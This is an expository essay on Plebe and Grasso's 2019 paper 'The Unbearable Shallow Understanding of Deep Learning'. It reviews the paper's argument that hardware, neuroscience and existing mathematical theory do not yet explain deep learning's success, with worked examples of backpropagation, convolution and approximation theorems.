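# Plebe and Grasso's "The Unbearable Shallow Understanding of Deep Learning" (2019)

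## What does the paper ask, and what does it conclude?

In *The Unbearable Shallow Understanding of Deep Learning* (2019), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Alessio Plebe and Giorgio Grasso ask why deep learning succeeds and conclude that most of the explanation is still unknown. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers build a large mathematical function out of simple units and use examples to adjust its numbers until its errors become small. Few people had expected its rapid rise in the 2010s.

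The "shallow understanding" of the title is people's understanding of deep learning. The title is easy to misread because philosophers also debate whether machines understand the sentences or pictures they process. Engineers can train deep learning systems but cannot say why the training works as well as it does, and Plebe and Grasso are asking about this gap in theory. Segessenmann and colleagues (2023) read the paper this way in *Deep Learning & the Humanities*, citing it for the point that "our theoretical insight into why DL performs so well is still shallow".

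Physicists had made the same complaint. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), which is in Plebe and Grasso's bibliography, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick wrote that people understand many neural network algorithms only heuristically, knowing from experience that certain training procedures on large data sets give excellent results. They compared this to knowing that a given curriculum teaches a child certain skills without understanding in any depth how the child's brain acquires them.

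Plebe and Grasso both work at the University of Messina and have engineering backgrounds. Plebe's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists a degree in electronic engineering, almost two decades of research on image processing and robotics for agriculture, a doctorate in the philosophy of language, and then a career in Messina's department of cognitive science. The University of Messina (2023) approved Grasso for an associate professorship in information processing systems. The two were writing together by 2001, on how a harvesting robot can locate round fruit, and later turned to the history and philosophy of computing. Plebe and Grasso (2016) argued in *The Brain in Silicon* that the usual case for modelling computer hardware on the brain is theoretically flawed. In 2017 they gave a conference paper on how "learning" became "deep".

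The abstract and reference list of the 2019 paper are public, but only authorised users can open the publisher's PDF of the full 39-page text in Messina's repository. The abstract is more detailed than most and gives Plebe and Grasso's conclusion at each step of the argument.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Training means finding good weights. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a long historical survey that Plebe and Grasso cite, gives the usual measure of how bad the current weights are. If the network's output on some example is $x$ and the correct answer is $d$, the error is

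$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - d)^2$$

For example, a single unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 0.25 has a weighted sum of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1$. With a common nonlinear function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, the output is also 1. If the correct answer is 2, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2)^2 = 0.5$.

Calculus shows which way to move the weights. The rate at which the error changes with a weight (its gradient) is the output minus the correct answer, times the slope of the nonlinear function, times the input that the weight multiplies. The slope here is 1, so the gradient is $-1 \times 1 \times 1 = -1$ for the first weight and $-1 \times 1 \times 2 = -2$ for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error. The training rule subtracts a small fraction of its gradient from each weight, and this fraction is called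 the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.45, the output becomes $0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5$, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The second weight moved twice as far because its input was twice as large, so changing it has more effect on the output.

Training a real network repeats this for a great many weights and examples. The rule uses only the training data, but the goal is generalization, which means good performance on examples outside that data. The procedure does not guarantee generalization, and Schmidhuber introduces it with the words "the hope is".

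Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between input and output, changes what a network can compute. The textbook example is XOR ("one or the other but not both"), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit fires whenever $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $t$. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so $t$ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed $t$. But then their sum also exceeds $t$ and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1, so no choice of weights lets a single unit compute XOR.

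Two hidden units solve the problem. One computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the other computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, with negative sums set to zero as before. The output is the first minus twice the second. With one input on, the hidden units give 1 and 0, and the output is 1. With both on, they give 2 and 1, and the output is 0. With neither on, both hidden units and the output are 0.

Further hidden layers take the output of earlier ones as their input, so units late in the network can respond to combinations of patterns that earlier units have detected. A network with one hidden layer is usually called shallow, and one with several is called deep. However, when Schmidhuber asked experts where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, he got no conclusive answer.

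### From shallow to deep

Plebe and Grasso include a history of the field's successes and setbacks, and their bibliography contains the works that most accounts treat as turning points. The history begins with a theory of the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false. They proved that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, some net of neurons behaves as the expression describes. As one example, they drew a small net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for a moment but only cold when held there longer.

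This made it reasonable to think of nervous tissue as something that computes. Their nets did not learn, however. One of the paper's assumptions is that the net's structure stays fixed, so somebody has to work out the wiring in advance.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, objected to this. Real nervous systems differ from one animal to the next and start out, Rosenblatt supposed, with largely random connections, so a theory that needs an exact wiring diagram cannot be right about them. The perceptron was a hypothetical machine with a "retina" of sensory points, a set of association units connected to those points at random, and a set of response units. An association unit fired if the sum of its inputs reached a threshold. Units that were active during training grew stronger, so the same stimulus became more likely to produce the same response. Rosenblatt described the machine with probability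 theory, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had used logic. The new expectation was that a machine might learn its behaviour from examples, without anyone designing the circuit.

Rosenblatt's network had three layers of units but could adjust only the weights between the middle layer and the output, as the Nobel Committee for Physics explains in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). It could therefore learn to use the combinations its fixed middle layer supplied, but could not find better ones. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on such limitations, with XOR as the simple example. The Committee holds that the book led to a gap in funding for neural network research. In *The Brain in Silicon* (2015), an abstract for the talk behind their 2016 paper, Plebe and Grasso likewise count Minsky among the most authoritative voices behind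 the dismissal of the whole field. They add that Minsky had designed the first neural computer, with 40 "neurons" made of tubes, motors and clutches.

The mathematics in the 1969 book was sound, but people drew overly pessimistic conclusions from it. Schmidhuber finds it surprising in hindsight that a book about single-layer perceptrons discouraged anyone, since researchers in Ukraine had been training networks with several layers since 1965 and described one with eight layers in 1971.

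The field lacked a widely known way to train hidden layers. In the worked example above, the unit's error was calculated from the correct answer, but a hidden unit has no correct answer of its own. Backpropagation calculates a hidden unit's error signal by adding up the error signals of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, then multiplying the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own function. It then calculates the gradients for the weights leading into the hidden unit the same way as in the example, and moves back another layer. The backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

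David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their demonstration of this in 1986, after which the standard objection to neural networks no longer held. The Nobel Committee for Physics says they reinvented a scheme that others had already applied to related problems, and that their more important contribution was to show that networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are unsolvable without one. Schmidhuber traces the efficient method to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis and its first use on neural networks to Paul Werbos in 1981, and credits the 1986 paper with making it popular.

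By the late 1980s, practitioners had found that extra hidden layers often brought no benefit, and many were reassured by a theorem that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function. Part of the trouble was the backward pass, which multiplies the error signal by another factor at each layer. If each factor is one half, less than a thousandth of the signal is left after ten layers, and the weights in the early layers hardly change. If the factors are larger than one, the signal explodes instead. Schmidhuber dates a full understanding of this problem to 1991. Through the decade around 2000, other machine learning methods dominated many practical applications.

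Many researchers had thought it infeasible to train deep, densely connected networks, but in 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, with related work by Hinton and other colleagues, reported a way to do it. They trained the layers one at a time. The first layer learned to capture regularities in raw, unlabelled data, the next did the same with the first layer's output, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusted the whole network using labels. A network trained this way misread 1.2% of the digits in MNIST, a standard test of handwriting recognition. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, had already reached 0.4% in 2003 with the help of distorted copies of the training images. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) credits the layer-by-layer strategy with making very deep networks trainable, and the name "deep learning" dates from about the same time.

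In 2010 a deep network reached an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST without the layer-by-layer preparation. It was trained by ordinary backpropagation, using distorted images and fast graphics processors. Schmidhuber points out that most of the networks that won contests in the following years also did without the preparation. This matters for Plebe and Grasso's question because an observer in 2006 could reasonably have explained the success of deep networks by the new training procedure, yet within a few years the procedure proved unnecessary and the networks were more successful than before.

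In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton changed minds outside the field when their deep convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, which used a large collection of labelled photographs. Deep networks had already beaten people at a narrow visual task in 2011, when a group that included Schmidhuber entered a set of them in a traffic-sign contest. Their error rate was 0.56%, about half that of the human test subjects. But road signs and handwritten digits are tidy, so success with them was much easier to dismiss as a special case than success with photographs of ordinary objects. By the end of 2018, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in Nautilus, observed that virtually all the attention in artificial intelligence since 2012 had gone to deep learning.

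### The argument

A technique that most practitioners had given up on had become central to the field, using a decades-old algorithm. Plebe and Grasso first ask how much of this success is real. They define success precisely, to exclude what is due to marketing or the sociology of research, and judge that something of value remains and needs explaining.

Plebe and Grasso then consider the two causes people most often credit, faster computing hardware and findings from neuroscience, and judge both relevant but insufficient for a full explanation. Next, they review attempts to give deep learning mathematical foundations. They think this is the most promising approach, but that the results so far are too scattered and apply only to very limited classes of network. They conclude that most of what would explain why deep learning works is still to be understood, and that the field needs more research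 on its theoretical foundations.

Plebe and Grasso write that it remains to be understood why deep learning works "at all", which is less of an exaggeration than it may seem. The single unit above had only two weights, and it was obvious which way to adjust them. For networks in general, finding weights that fit a given set of training data exactly is NP-complete, as Schmidhuber notes, so no known method is guaranteed to do this efficiently in every case. This result concerns the worst case and an exact fit, so it does not contradict the success of deep learning. But that success must depend on something about the networks, the data or the training that makes the problems people care about easier than the worst ones. Even if a network fits its training data well, we would still need to explain why it generalizes to new data.

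The argument works largely by elimination, so it depends on the list of candidate explanations. The abstract names hardware and neuroscience as the two main factors. A reader might add the growth of large labelled data sets, given ImageNet's effect on the field. The conclusion also combines a finding with a recommendation. Someone could agree that faster chips and brain science don't fully explain deep learning's success, and that the existing theorems cover only narrow cases, but still doubt that more theorems are the best way to find out why it works.

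## Do faster computers and brain science explain deep learning's success?

Plebe and Grasso's definition of success leaves out influences such as companies' advertising and researchers following one another to where the money is, which can make a field look successful. Plebe made a similar point two years later with Arianna Pavone, a colleague at Messina, in *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain* (2021). They accept that marketing and sociology have helped deep learning, but consider it obvious that these cannot explain how well the algorithms work.

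### Measuring success

The 2012 ImageNet contest measured deep learning's success in a way that publicity could not affect. Contestants wrote programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers withheld the correct labels for the test photographs and counted an error only if all five of a program's guesses were wrong. The winning deep convolutional network had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers working on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

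Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, explain that the winning figure comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also learned from additional ImageNet photographs. Five networks without those photographs reached 16.4%, so the extra data account for at most about one point of the eleven-point lead.

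A contest result only records past performance, though, and the people who moved into deep learning after 2012 were betting that it would solve problems it had not yet solved. Philosophers of science call the judgement behind such a bet "heuristic appraisal", which means judging a theory or technique by how promising it is for future work. Plebe and Grasso cite a chapter on the subject, *Heuristic appraisal*, in which the philosopher Thomas Nickles (2006) asks where it belongs in the traditional division between discovering an idea and justifying it. The National Science Foundation, which funded an earlier project of Nickles's on the subject, said that such a judgement considers whether a technique can overcome the difficulties blocking progress and whether it raises interesting new questions.

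The usual alternative is to ask how well the existing data support a theory. Nickles (2015), in *Heuristic Appraisal at the Frontier of Research*, calls this confirmational appraisal. He argues that creative scientists often give it less weight than a theory's promise, and may even abandon a theory they believe to be true because it leaves them nothing interesting to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Discovery* similarly distinguishes weak evaluations, which give reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, from strong ones, which give reasons to accept it as at least approximately true.

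This distinction suits deep learning because a training method is neither true nor false. It also explains how researchers could reasonably adopt the method without knowing why it works. They needed only evidence that it would keep solving problems, and by 2019 there was plenty. Buckner (2019), in *Deep Learning*, an introduction for philosophers, points out that deep networks had far exceeded the predicted limits of artificial intelligence by recognising complex objects in natural photographs and beating world champions at Go and chess. Buckner adds that there was still no universally accepted explanation of why they work so well.

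Heuristic appraisal judges a method by its promise, which marketing can exaggerate. Neural networks looked very promising in the late 1980s and then disappointed many of their supporters. When researchers decide whether to pursue a method, it can be hard to tell a good appraisal from hype. The difference only becomes clear when the method does or does not solve the next problems. Deep learning did solve them, so its success needs an explanation.

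### Faster hardware

Faster computers are an obvious candidate for explaining deep learning's success, because running or training a network is nearly all matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very well.

Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ units. Its weights form a grid $W$ with one row per unit. If the inputs for a batch of $B$ examples form the columns of a second grid $X$, then the weighted sum for unit $i$ on example $j$ is

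$$(WX)_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{ik}X_{kj}$$

For 100 examples, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units computes 100,000 weighted sums. Each sum takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of 100 million. No sum depends on another, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once. The backward pass has the same form, since it multiplies error signals by the same grid of weights with rows and columns swapped.

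An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that are good at long and varied sequences of instructions. Engineers designed graphics processors for video games, which require computing the colour of a huge number of pixels many times a second, with much the same arithmetic for each. These chips therefore have many simple cores that perform the same operation on different data, which is also what a layer of a neural network requires.

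Krizhevsky and colleagues, who won the contest, trained their network for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. It had 60 million weights, and the main limits on its size were the cards' memory and how long the researchers were willing to train it. They expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger data sets, so they thought hardware was a large part of the reason for deep learning's success.

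Engineers had tried to build fast hardware for neural networks before. Plebe and Grasso's bibliography includes papers on L-Neuro, a 1990 digital chip with on-chip learning, and on GALATEA, a European project that was designing neural chips by 1992. These belonged to a wave of funded projects in Europe, the United States and Japan. Pavone and Plebe report that almost none of the results had matured by the start of this century. Large projects to simulate the brain drove a later wave, which was supposed to bring another revolution in chip design but had not done so when Pavone and Plebe wrote.

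Chips designed for neural networks in the early 1990s had little lasting effect, but chips designed for games later helped to make neural networks famous. This counts against the idea that neural networks had lacked only suitable hardware. It is weak evidence about speed itself, though, because the earlier chips may have been too slow, and nobody then had a set of labelled photographs as large as ImageNet to train networks on.

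A better argument against the hardware explanation is that speed changes how long training takes, not which weights it produces. Suppose somebody in 1990 had run the same training program on a machine ten thousand times slower, with enough memory to hold it. Six days of training would have taken about 164 years, but the network would have ended up with the same weights and classified photographs just as well. So speed explains why someone had such a network in 2012 and nobody had one in 1990, but not why those weights give the right answer for photographs outside the training set. Nor does speed alone explain why deep networks overtook other methods, which could also use better computers.

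This argument is sound but incomplete, because it treats hardware as affecting only waiting time. In practice, researchers choose a design by training many candidates and keeping the best, so faster machines also lead to better designs. Some ideas also bring large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, which sends each input through only part of the network, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$. If so, there is no single way to divide the gain at the larger scale between the idea and the computer.

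Recent evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fits this picture. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

These two statements are compatible because researchers also need computers to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

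$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for research})^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, doubling computing power alone by about 1.37, and doubling both by 2. Increasing only one input brings diminishing returns.

Kaplan is describing recent models, and hardware could have mattered more in the rise of deep learning after 2012, because the switch to graphics processors was a large, sudden gain for methods that mostly existed already. Still, if better algorithms have mattered more than bigger training runs even at a company with enormous computing resources, this supports Plebe and Grasso's judgement that hardware is not the whole explanation. But "algorithmic progress" doesn't supply the rest of the explanation. The term covers any change in method that gives better results for the same computation, and people can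 find such changes by experiment without knowing why they help.

### The debt to the brain

The second popular explanation is that deep networks work well because they resemble the brain. This has some historical basis. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge or bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to a particular angle over a range of places. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from many simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

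In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a similar arrangement into a network called the Neocognitron. It alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that pooled the output of neighbouring detectors, so it could recognise a pattern that had shifted position. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were training a network with a related layout to read handwritten zip codes, using backpropagation. Convolutional networks, including the ImageNet winner, are based on this work.

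A row of five pixels, 0 0 1 1 0, can illustrate the layout, with 0 for dark and 1 for light. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 0, −1. Setting negative values to zero leaves 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the only place that dark turns to light. A pooling unit that takes the largest of these values outputs 1. If the pattern shifts one pixel to the right, to 0 0 0 1 1, the filter gives 0, 0, 1, 0, and the pooling unit still outputs 1. The filter corresponds to the simple cells and the pooling unit to a complex cell.

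The layout also needs far fewer weights. A filter covering five by five pixels has 25 weights however big the picture is, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale picture has 50,176. The network can also use what it learns about edges in one corner in every other corner. This partly explains why convolutional networks generalize to new photographs, and the explanation came from neuroscience. But it applies best to images, and most of the networks behind today's chatbots work extremely well without being convolutional.

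The way networks learn owes much less to the brain. Plebe and Grasso grant that the general idea of learning from experience comes from biology. But the method comes from mathematics, where Augustin-Louis Cauchy was already using gradient descent in 1847. They argue that this method differs drastically from learning in the brain, and add that attempts to copy the brain more closely have generally made performance worse. Hinton worked on a more biologically plausible network, the Boltzmann machine, which never performed as well as networks trained by backpropagation. In 2018 a group including Hinton tested several learning rules with some claim to biological plausibility and found that they did far worse than backpropagation on large benchmarks. SPAUN, a large simulation whose structure broadly matches that of the cortex, is useful for studying cognition but can't compete with deep learning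 in applications.

Pavone and Plebe conclude that developers have succeeded partly because of their partial indifference to biology. Developers choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate largely by trial and error and keep whatever works. Pavone and Plebe compare this process to natural selection, but admit that the comparison is loose because developers, unlike evolution, have a goal.

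Plebe and Grasso give good evidence against the claim that making a network more like the brain improves it, but weaker evidence that ignoring the brain helps. Researchers have put far more effort into improving ordinary backpropagation than into more brain-like alternatives, and they have used hardware that suits backpropagation. These advantages may explain some of the gap in performance.

### Do trained networks resemble the visual system?

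Even if developers ignored the brain, training could have led their networks to a solution similar to the brain's. Plebe and Grasso cite important experiments on both sides of this question.

Yamins and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared networks with recordings from macaque monkeys. The monkeys looked at 5,760 images of 64 objects on varied backgrounds while electrodes recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The researchers optimised their network to categorise objects, without using the neural data. They then predicted the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of the top layer's outputs, fitting the sum on some images and testing it on others. The network accounted for 48.5% of the variation in the responses, after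 allowing for noise. Its middle layers predicted responses well in V4, an area earlier in the same pathway.

This was impressive for a network that had never been trained on neural data. But the same study found that, across many candidate networks, those that categorised objects better also predicted neural responses better. This suggests that the networks' success may cause their resemblance to the brain. If recognising objects pushes both evolution and training towards similar solutions, the resemblance results from the network's success and cannot explain it.

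Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) tested behaviour instead of neurons. They collected over a million trials in which 1,472 people and five macaques had to tell apart pairs drawn from 24 kinds of object, making 276 tasks across 2,400 images. The best convolutional networks confused the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did. But none of the networks they tested predicted which individual images the primates would find hard, and simple changes to the networks did not fix this.

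The agreement holds at a coarse level but not at a finer one. Similarly, if two students found the same chapters of a textbook difficult but got different questions wrong, a teacher would suspect that they were solving the problems differently.

Gokce and Schrimpf's *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025) compared more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As the scale of training increased, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match with neural activity levelled off. If networks recognised objects well because they resembled the brain's inner workings, it would be odd for their performance to keep improving after that resemblance had levelled off.

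Researchers also disagree about what a good match between networks and brains would explain. Most of this literature asks whether networks explain the brain, while Plebe and Grasso ask the reverse. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, describe the usual standard in that field, which is that understanding a system requires identifying its parts, their organisation and their activities, and showing how these produce its behaviour. Prediction alone does not meet this standard. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, add that a modeller has to specify which features of a network should match the brain. They cite an experiment in which activity from even the early visual areas could reproduce a network's categorisations only when it was fed into one of the network's late layers. This is evidence against a simple layer-by-layer match,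 but other kinds of similarity remain possible.

Colaço and colleagues also report critics' worry that such models explain one thing we don't understand in terms of another. The worry applies just as much to using the brain to explain deep networks. Nobody has a full account of how the visual cortex recognises a chair, so even a perfect match between cortex and network wouldn't explain why either succeeds.

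### Several causes together

The best reply to Plebe and Grasso is that causes that are insufficient separately can be sufficient together. A match, for example, needs both friction and oxygen to light. A defender of the popular explanations could agree that neither hardware nor neuroscience is enough and still hold that, together with backpropagation and large labelled data sets, they explain deep learning's success.

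The history gives this reply some support. By 1989 researchers had the layout of convolutional networks and a way to train them. The networks succeeded once researchers also had the 1.2 million labelled photographs that Krizhevsky and colleagues used and machines fast enough to learn from them. Explanations in biology often combine partial accounts in this way. Colaço and colleagues point out that scientists explain how a neuron fires by using separate models of the cell's ion channels, of the voltages across its membrane and of how these change over time, and no single model explains the whole process. If Plebe and Grasso's argument required a single factor to explain everything, that standard would be too strict.

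However, a list of ingredients that reliably produces a result may not explain it. The ImageNet winner had 60 million weights. Each of its 1.2 million training labels picked one category out of 1,000, which is about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five weights. A network with so many weights could fit its training photographs and do badly on new ones. To prevent this, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs and switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step of training. These precautions worked, but the list of ingredients does not explain why training settled on weights that suit new photographs when so many others would have fitted the old ones.

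## Can mathematics explain why deep networks work?

For a network like the ImageNet winner to succeed, some setting of its 60 million weights has to classify photographs well, training has to find such a setting, and the weights it finds have to work on photographs outside the training set. Mathematicians call these the problems of approximation, optimisation and generalisation, and a theorem about one can leave the other two unresolved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, still starts from this division and treats the theory as a family of "partially overlapping explanatory programs".

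### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Plebe and Grasso cite both papers. Take any continuous function $f$ of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

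whose output is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$ for every $x$. Here $N$ is the number of hidden units, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped nonlinear function, and $a_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are numbers that training could adjust.

The universal approximation theorem can't explain why depth helps, because it needs only one hidden layer. It also puts no limit on $N$, the number of units in that layer. The property isn't special to neural networks either, since polynomials can also approximate any continuous function.

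In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick use a counting argument to explain why no theorem this general could guarantee a network of practical size. There are $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, and $2^{2^n}$ functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. Specifying one of these functions generally takes $2^n$ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once $n$ exceeds 260. A photograph has far more inputs than that. Networks can therefore be useful only if the functions people care about are a tiny and unusual subset, and a theory has to identify what is unusual about them.

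Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir (2016), also in Plebe and Grasso's bibliography, found a function for which a second hidden layer provably helps. Its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, and it flips many times as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with relatively few units. The first layer approximates the square of each input, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer turns that into the right output. But each unit in the first hidden layer responds to a weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies along one direction and is constant along every perpendicular direction. Eldan and Shamir proved that with only one hidden layer, the number of units needed to approximate the function even moderately well grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

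Multiplication is an easier example to work through. Since $(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2 = 4uv$, anything that can square numbers can also multiply them: for 3 and 5, $64 - 4 = 60$, and a quarter of that is 15. A smooth nonlinear function provides the squares, because for small $z$

$$\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) \approx 2\sigma(0) + \sigma''(0)\,z^2 .$$

Two units can approximate a square, so four can approximate the product of two numbers. Scaling the inputs down and then the result back up makes the approximation as accurate as desired.

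A deep network can multiply 16 numbers in pairs, computing 8 products, then 4, then 2, then 1. Each of these 15 multiplications takes 4 units, so the network uses 60 units in four hidden layers, which Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick round up to $4n = 64$. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ units, about a thousand times as many. For 32 numbers, the same formulas give 128 units for the deep network and more than four billion for the shallow one.

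The proof requires a smooth nonlinear function, so it doesn't cover the function the ImageNet winner used, which has a corner at zero. And if the 16 inputs can only be 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when all of them are 1, so a single unit that fires when their sum exceeds 15.5 is enough. A shallow network therefore needs exponentially many units to multiply one kind of input but only one unit for another, so any explanation of why depth helps has to take the data into account.

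Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick look to physics for an explanation. The world tends to produce data in steps. For example, an animal with a certain shape and colouring takes up a posture, light falls on it, and a camera records the result. A network that undoes one step at a time will have many layers. Physical influences are also mostly local and work the same way everywhere, so a network has less to represent. Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 pressure readings. A model that allows every pair to interact needs 501,501 parameters. If only neighbouring readings interact, it needs about 2,000, and if the interactions are also the same at all times, it needs 3. This plausibly explains why small networks succeed in physics, but the three concede that one has to judge case by case whether the explanation applies to other data.

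In *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) instead conjecture that everyday data have short descriptions that take many successive steps to unpack, and that doing the steps in parallel can't shorten the process. They also say that most rival explanations analyse only one kind of network.

Theorists have since turned from what deep networks could represent to what they learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), describes proofs that networks can learn some functions from fewer examples than simpler methods need, by finding the few directions in the data that matter. These proofs typically assume that the inputs follow a bell curve. The survey acknowledges that each model studied in this way captures only part of how nonlinear networks learn, and that no unified framework has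 emerged. Plebe and Grasso's words "scattered" and "limited" still describe this part of the theory.

### The renormalization analogy

Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab (2014), whom Plebe and Grasso also cite, used renormalization, a method from physics, to explain what the layers do. Renormalization describes a system at coarser and coarser scales. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down. A physicist replaces each block of four spins with one spin that stands for the block, works out how the blocks influence one another, and repeats the procedure. This removes details that matter only at small scales.

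Mehta and Schwab compared a version of this method, due to Leo Kadanoff, with stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, the networks that Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained layer by layer in 2006. Such a machine has visible units $v$ and hidden units $h$, and gives each joint state an energy $E(v,h)$, with low energy meaning high probability. Kadanoff's method ties the original spins $v$ to the coarse spins $h$ with an adjustable function $T(v,h)$. If $H(v)$ is the energy of the original spins, the two procedures match when

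$$T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h).$$

With this substitution, the coarse spins and the hidden units have the same probabilities. Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack on a simulated magnet. The stack's hidden units came to track compact blocks of neighbouring spins, although the network started with no information about which spins were neighbours.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that renormalization has little to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data, which is what these machines do, because a physicist first has to choose what to predict. Someone who wants to know whether a liquid will burn a finger can summarise some $10^{23}$ particles by their temperature, but nothing in the particle data singles out temperature without that question. In 2016, Schwab and Mehta had replied to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that its criticism misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure and left their mapping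 intact.

The mapping can be correct and still explain little. It shows that two sets of equations have the same form, but not that a network trained on photographs discards the right details, and the difference between a cat and a dog is not simply a matter of scale. It also applies to a kind of network that most contest winners were already doing without by 2012, so "limited" is a fair description. Physics has contributed more by other routes. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, organise their review around the geometry of the error, infinitely wide networks, and training as a random process.

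### Whether training finds good weights

Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen (2018) borrowed from the physics of gases. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and the three treated the units of a very wide network in the same way. Their network has one hidden layer (they call it "two-layer" because they count the output), and its output is an average over $N$ units:

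$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Picture each unit as a point whose coordinates $\theta$ are its weights. The order of the units makes no difference to the average, so when $N$ is large only the density $\rho$ of the points matters. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved that training with small steps changes this density approximately according to the equation

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla\Psi), \qquad \Psi(\theta) = V(\theta) + \int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(\theta')\,d\theta' ,$$

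with a suitable choice of time unit. The points flow downhill on the landscape $\Psi$. The term $V$ is low where a unit's output matches the target. The term $U$ is high where two units do the same job, so it pushes redundant units apart. Since other units contribute to $\Psi$, the landscape changes as they move. For several specific tasks the three used the equation to prove that training comes close to the lowest achievable error. This is real progress on a problem that is intractable in the worst case.

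But it leaves out depth, which is what Plebe and Grasso most wanted explained. It also assumes a new example at every training step, so it doesn't cover training that reuses a limited set of examples. In a 2019 paper that Plebe and Grasso cite, Nguyen proposed equations for networks with several hidden layers, but did not prove them rigorously.

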